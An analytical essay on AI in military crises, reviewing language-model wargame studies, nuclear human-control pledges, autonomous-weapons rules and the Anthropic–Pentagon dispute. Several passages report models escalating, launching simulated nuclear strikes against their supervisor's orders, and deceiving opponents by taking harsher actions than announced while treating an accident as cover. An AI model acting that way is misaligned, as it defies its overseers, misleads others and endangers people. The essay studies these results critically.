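### From human players to language models

RAND published one of the first wargames with AI on both sides in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human experts played governments in a future crisis in East Asia and decided how much autonomy to give their forces. Some players used the level of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. This was a single game, with no matching game in which humans controlled the same forces, so it's unclear how much of the escalation was due to autonomy.

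In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models play national leaders in a simulation. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), one model played all eight countries in each run, which lasted 14 simulated days, and chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The experiment covered five models and three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start.

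All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The worst was a version of GPT-4 without the usual further training on people's ratings of answers. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. They also summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models. Some of these launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

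Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions, and their differences on the rest varied by model. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they simulated a discussion among the players or only stated the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the effect of a player's background. These results are more mixed than the common summary that models are more aggressive than people.

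### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In each turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose the action it would actually take. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

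In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or uses. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced an action with a more severe one, to imitate an accident or a disobedient officer. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scored at 950 and 725, and the rule raised both to 1,000. (Some of the paper's footnotes say GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text is clear that it did not.)

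Accidents of this kind happened in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. In one game, Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government deciding whether to believe "our AI did it" should therefore also consider that a real accident can hide a later deliberate act.

### Signals and deception

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced in 72 to 75% of turns, and Gemini in 50%. Claude's reliability depended on how far the crisis had gone:

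| Level of Claude's action | As announced | Milder than announced | More severe than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

An opponent that came to trust Claude in the early turns would have underestimated it later. The opponents could see Claude's recent record but did not adjust to it.

Payne calls this deception and says it was spontaneous. "Spontaneous" is too strong, because the models had to give an announcement and an action separately, and the rules allowed the two to differ. The models did not have to come up with bluffing themselves. But Claude's pattern is too regular to be carelessness, and Claude sometimes explained in its private reasoning why it was going further than it had announced.

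One of Payne's main examples is less convincing. In a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger actions than it took, and Payne argues that it exploited this reputation to strike by surprise on the last turn. But on that turn GPT-5.2 chose the action it had announced, which was scored at 725, and the accident rule turned that action into all-out war. If Gemini was deceived, it was by the earlier empty threats.

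Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it lost all four matches without a deadline but won six of eight with one, and the median of its highest actions rose from 175 to 900. Payne admits that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change. Even so, a developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

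### Fifty words that calm a model

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce the escalation in Rivera's neutral scenario with changes that any user could make. They ran ten simulations for each change with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model with little safety training. They scored escalation by assigning −2 points to a peaceful action and up to 60 to a nuclear one.

One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Others added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

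| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first plans how to balance its goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first considers how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%. The unchanged model took about six nuclear actions across all countries and simulations, and the instruction to consider de-escalation reduced this to zero. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, but with the best changes it ended about 40% lower than in the unchanged game.

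Elbaum and Panter's results are too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything it wanted could have scored very well.

The same model also played all eight countries, so every government received the calming instruction, whereas a real government can't edit its enemy's prompt. In Payne's open-ended games, a fairly restrained GPT-5.2 faced less restrained opponents and lost every time. A commander who expected that result might remove the calming instruction. If fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation, other words could probably increase it.

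### What such games can show

The models' decisions depend heavily on the role and scenario they are given. According to Elbaum and Panter, Jensen and colleagues tested seven models in 400 scenarios and found that the models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and some scenarios warned that the opportunity might not come again. A model that behaves recklessly in that role may be following its instructions. But the role can't explain everything, because different models behaved quite differently in the same scenario.

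Payne's games also made concessions unattractive, which probably helps explain why models playing to win never chose to give anything up. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. A real leader can accept a compromise that leaves both sides dissatisfied, ask for better intelligence, or delay the decision.

Payne also did not have people play the same scenarios with the same scoring, which would have been the right baseline. Lamparth's older and smaller comparison with human players is still useful for that reason. States' record of not using nuclear weapons in war since 1945 is a poor baseline because players in a game don't risk losing real cities.

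We can learn very little from these games about how AI makes fast decisions. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words in all, or roughly 1,200 words for each side in each turn. A missile-defence system that has to respond within two seconds doesn't have time to write that much.

Military systems differ from chatbots that play presidents in simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American programmes that use language models for planning, such as Thunderforge, which is meant to draft plans and test possible courses of action under human oversight. Drinkall ran 90 simulations with three ordinary commercial or public models and expressly did not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. His measure of how much civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. This increase may be the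 more relevant warning for military planning, because a tool that gradually suggests harsher options could affect a long campaign even if humans approve every strike.

The games are therefore weak evidence of what states would do with AI, but much better evidence that a model's restraint in one test may disappear when the wording, deadline or opponent changes.

### Why most wars would stay slow

Sceptics reply that software rarely limits the speed of a war. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to reach another continent, and a cruise missile travelling at 250 metres a second takes 33 minutes to cover 500 km. Troops need fuel, ships take days to arrive, and leaders need time to consult allies and argue with ministers. If a country's forces can survive a first strike, its leaders gain little by responding within two seconds, and they may lose a great deal if the alarm is false.

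CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 game in which 29 people with at least ten years of national-security experience managed a fictional crisis between nuclear powers. Only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was. The groups' choices in the first round didn't differ significantly, and most players combined diplomacy with other measures. CSIS argues that no senior leader is likely to hand over all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

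With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. It tested whether knowing about a rival's AI changes what people do, and no automated forces fought each other. But some players worried that the rival's automated warning system might misread extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack.

The argument from flight times also has a gap, because a missile's flight time limits the speed of an exchange only if each side waits for the missile to land. If a system replies as soon as its sensors detect a launch, replies may come seconds apart even though the missiles take half an hour to arrive.

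The sceptics are least convincing about cyber operations, where an attack arrives almost instantly and an automated defender can react in less than a second. The attack on Hugging Face did not turn into a flash war, because the company did not strike back. Attackers also have to find a weakness before they can use it, which slows an exchange, though AI agents may shorten that search. If an automated cyber exchange disabled a country's warning radars, its government could expect a missile attack, and a slower war might follow.

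Close-range missile defence is the other weak point. A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second hits a ship 67 seconds after coming over the horizon 20 km away. A crew facing several has good reason to let the computer fire. Shooting down a missile doesn't by itself make a conflict worse, but the system may hit a friendly or civilian aircraft, as Patriot hit friendly ones in 2003, or its owners may also allow it to fire back at whoever launched the missile.

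A one-minute clash between machines could sink a ship, though the sceptics are probably right that machines could not fight a whole war in five minutes. After such a clash, leaders would have plenty of time to think, but they would be responding to the deaths of sailors and an attack that nobody could yet explain. Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons don't address this risk, because the clash would involve other weapons.

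### What failed in the market, and what stopped it

In the 2010 crash, the interpreting step failed first. The fund's program treated high trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but many of the trades were the same contracts being resold repeatedly. The deciding step then failed because the program did not take price into account.

A person could have noticed the falling price within seconds, and the pause came about four and a half minutes after the steepest fall began. But the last half-second of stop orders was too fast for any human check. The exchange's software caught the fall in the futures market, and people corrected the worst trades in individual shares afterwards.

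Both the regulators and the trading records provide strong evidence that automation contributed to the crash, although nothing indicates that machine learning played a part. The evidence that a flash war could happen is much weaker. RAND's game and the experiments with language models show that automated or AI-led forces can escalate in a simulation, but no real conflict has yet tested the argument.

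## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and autonomous weapons

No real war has yet shown whether people can stop machines that are escalating a conflict. In 1983, however, a Soviet officer had a few minutes to decide whether a computer warning of a nuclear attack was real.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. The bunker received data from Oko, a new satellite system for detecting missile launches. Oko reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. In fact, its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and its software took this for the heat of rocket engines. (Oko did not use machine learning.)

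Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he had expected an American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he thought Oko's builders had rushed it into service. He also cited the Soviet ground radars, which had detected nothing, although missiles launched minutes earlier would still have been below their horizon. He said he was only about half sure, and he decided within roughly five minutes. He knew he was right only after about 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

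### What Petrov knew that Oko did not

Oko's computer rated the warning as highly reliable based only on satellite data. Petrov also considered how a nuclear war would probably start and how well engineers had tested the system. He had trained as an engineer, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned drills and knew little about how their software failed.

A programmer could have had Oko treat any attack by fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful, but that rule might have been wrong. Soviet leaders in 1983 feared a small surprise attack on their command posts, which could have begun with five missiles. Petrov's reasoning was sensible but not conclusive, and in a real attack his superiors would have lost several minutes because of it.

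In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. "Easily" is too strong, because Petrov couldn't launch anything. His superiors would have examined the warning, there would have been time to check it against radar, and political leaders would have had to order a launch. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would have wanted more evidence than a satellite warning.

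Those other checks might have failed too. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet air defences had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. We also can't infer from one correct decision how often duty officers decide correctly, and a colleague with different training might have passed the warning on.

### The time budget for a missile warning

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. If a government wants to launch its own missiles before the enemy's land, its leaders have:

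time for judgement = F − s − a − g − l

F is the missile's flight time, s the time satellites need to detect the launch, a the time officers need to assess the warning, g the time needed to gather the leader and advisers, and l the time needed to send the order and launch. If these steps take 2, 3, 5 and 5 minutes, the leader has 15 minutes left to decide.

Much of that time passes before a different kind of sensor can confirm the attack. A warhead travels at about 7 km a second, so a radar that first detects it 4,000 km away gives less than ten minutes' warning.

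| Warning | Flight time | Left for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, satellites only | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, after radar confirmation | 30 minutes | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Missile from a nearby submarine, satellites only | 12 minutes | None |

(The flight times are typical, but the other figures are assumptions. The second row also assumes that the leader and advisers gather while they wait for the radar.)

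Horowitz points out that recognizing launches faster could give leaders more time to think. In this example, a program that detected and assessed a launch instantly would save five minutes, which is a lot. But radar still couldn't detect a warhead until it rose above the horizon, so independent confirmation would come no sooner.

Only a government that plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land faces this deadline. A government that is sure some of its weapons will survive can wait for hours, and will know by then whether the attack was real.

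### What the nuclear-armed states have promised

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

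The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It places no limits on software that detects an attack, estimates how serious it is or recommends a response. It also does not define "human control" or provide any way to check compliance.

Other governments have made similar promises, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects:

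| State | Promise | Steps it clearly covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Advice and execution |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions | Advice and execution |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| China, 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" and control the weapons | Unclear |
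| India, 2026 | Decisions stay under human control | Decision |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" of decisions to use the weapons | Decision |

The list includes no promise from Israel or North Korea.

The American, British and French wording is broader because "informing" a decision should include early warning. But an officer who forwards every alarm without examining it would still count as a human in the loop. Petrov was useful because he did more than forward the alarm, but none of these pledges requires that.

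Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't define them clearly. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), a paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also finds that states have no shared definition of the main terms. The Arms Control Association says the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to enforce the principle of human control.

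United Nations votes have not changed this. In late 2025 more than 100 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October an Indian delegate told a UN committee that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, 75 states that support a ban on nuclear weapons called for full human control of them at a meeting around the start of December, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

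The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 also covers conventional weapons in Treasury Secretary Bessent's account. AsiaOne reports that he ruled out full autonomy for "major" actions and said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. A ship's automatic missile defence might meet the first condition but break the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

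### Why a weaker nuclear power might automate anyway

Horowitz argues that governments have little reason to accept the risks of automation if they are confident in their second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack for them to strike back. A government that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may accept those risks, because an automatic response might be its only way to retaliate. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that could be tempted.

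The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter partly for this purpose. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. According to most, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give lower-ranking officers the authority to launch and send out the order by rocket. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait. If he was right, some automation can give leaders more time for judgement.

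AI may also make governments less confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. Drones and linked sensors could help an enemy track the trucks and submarines that carry missiles. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a successful first strike. For example, a truck driving at 40 km an hour could be up to 20 km away after half an hour, anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. But in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises if it were losing ground to a rival.

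Horowitz also considers the opposing case, that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear war. Developers would also have to train a warning program on simulated attacks, which should make buyers cautious. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than it deserves. Later they may trust it too little, until experience brings their trust into line with its performance.

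Horowitz's argument explains why a promise may fail when a country needs it most, but the evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. Russia fits the argument poorly because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals but has still worked on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because its conventional forces are weaker than America's. If so, confidence in a second strike isn't the only thing that matters.

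### How advice alone can be dangerous

In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, James Johnson argues that AI could destabilise a nuclear crisis even if no government ever lets it launch a weapon. He is concerned with programs that only support human decisions, and argues that commanders who see one perform well in wargames may come to regard it as an authority and follow its advice even when other information contradicts it.

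Johnson argues that keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve this. People often make less effort when they share a task with others, which psychologists call social loafing, and he cites research suggesting they do the same with a machine. An officer may check a warning less carefully because she assumes the software has already checked it, while the software's designers assume she will check it herself.

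If Petrov had received a written assessment that put the chance of an attack at 97% and listed three possible responses, he could still have rejected it. But he would have had to argue against a detailed document within five minutes, and waiting might not have been one of the three. Kimball (2026) has a similar worry in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* about "algorithm-generated menus" that leave out more creative solutions.

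Johnson's claim that decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" goes beyond his evidence, which comes mostly from research on other kinds of work. He also notes that people taught about automation bias make fewer errors of some kinds, and acknowledges that AI might reduce human faults such as groupthink. His argument is strongest against the nuclear pledges, because most of them would permit everything he describes.

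### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does.

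Developers must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators need training and controls they can readily understand. A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them.

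The senior review does not cover weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises, because such attacks leave no time to approve each shot. But Patriot's operators had ten seconds to use their veto in these same conditions. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive comes closer than the nuclear promises to requiring real judgement, because it deals with what operators know about the weapon. However, it sets no minimum time for a decision, and "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons. It also covers only weapons, so it doesn't govern a program that only recommends targets for people to approve, as Maven did before the strike on the Minab school.

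The 2023 version was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon cited it by date. A defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress had passed neither by late November.

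### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Progress on international rules for autonomous weapons has been slower. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, meaning an agreement that may or may not be legally binding. The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva the following month. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting. A clear majority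 backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave way during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still included wording for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

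The final mandate gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it as a missed opportunity. The committee wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest.

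The United States also opposed a binding treaty. Løvold, who favours one, blames both it and Russia. But diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's report, said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for a compromise. Some governments argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. That law forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know or do before an autonomous weapon fires.

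Treaty supporters could now negotiate outside the CCW, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They could write stronger rules that way, but Russia and the United States would probably not join. If the talks stay within the CCW, the big military powers will take part and can veto anything they dislike. The mandate doesn't yet require either approval or judgement, because its contents haven't been written.

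### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a private company, tried to limit by contract how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without people. He didn't rule out such weapons for ever, and said the company had offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

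The Pentagon said it had no interest in doing either of these things, which law and policy already governed. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Its officials argued that an elected government is responsible for how the armed forces use their equipment, and that commanders can't depend on a company's permission in an emergency.

The Washington Post reported that the two sides had discussed a hypothetical missile attack on the United States. A defence official claimed that when Amodei was asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot the missile down, he said it could call the company and work something out. Anthropic denied this and said it had already agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whoever is right, a contract that required the military to call the company first would be useless if the missile were 15 minutes away.

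On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related order.

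The Pentagon has a good argument about who should make military policy, because voters can't remove a company's managers. But punishing a supplier for refusing certain terms goes much further than buying from someone else. Anthropic's concern about relying on policy was also reasonable, since the Pentagon can change its own directive.

Anthropic's limits would have done little to prevent hurried approval of targets. They ruled out weapons with no human involved, but allowed a commander to approve a long list of targets that Claude had helped prepare.

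### Approval or judgement

| Rule | Human approval | Time for judgement | Information for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | For nuclear use | Not required | Not required |
| American nuclear promise, 2026 | For nuclear use, with a human also involved in advice | Not required | Not specified |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Some human involvement | Not required | Not required |
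| Directive 3000.09 | Not for every shot | No minimum | Training, testing and clear controls |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Anthropic's contract terms | Human involvement in weapons use | Not required | Not required |

It is easier to write a rule that requires human approval than one that requires careful thought. A signature or a button press leaves a record, but an inspector would find it much harder to establish whether a president had really thought about a warning. A rule could still require conditions that make thinking possible, such as confirmation from two different kinds of sensor before any nuclear launch. Kimball suggests that nuclear powers also move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would give leaders more time than faster software could, but it would be hardest for the countries Horowitz worries about, which fear that their weapons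 won't survive an attack.

### How Petrov's alarm ended

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko failed at interpreting sensor data when its software misclassified sunlight as missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, corrected the error before anyone had to decide on a response.

Ground radars would have needed about 20 minutes of a missile's 30-minute flight to independently confirm the warning. Petrov decided in about five minutes, without that confirmation, that the warning was an error. The radars later detected no missiles.

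There is strong evidence that an automated system caused the false alarm, although modern AI played no part. The evidence that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is much weaker, because nobody knows what his superiors would have done.
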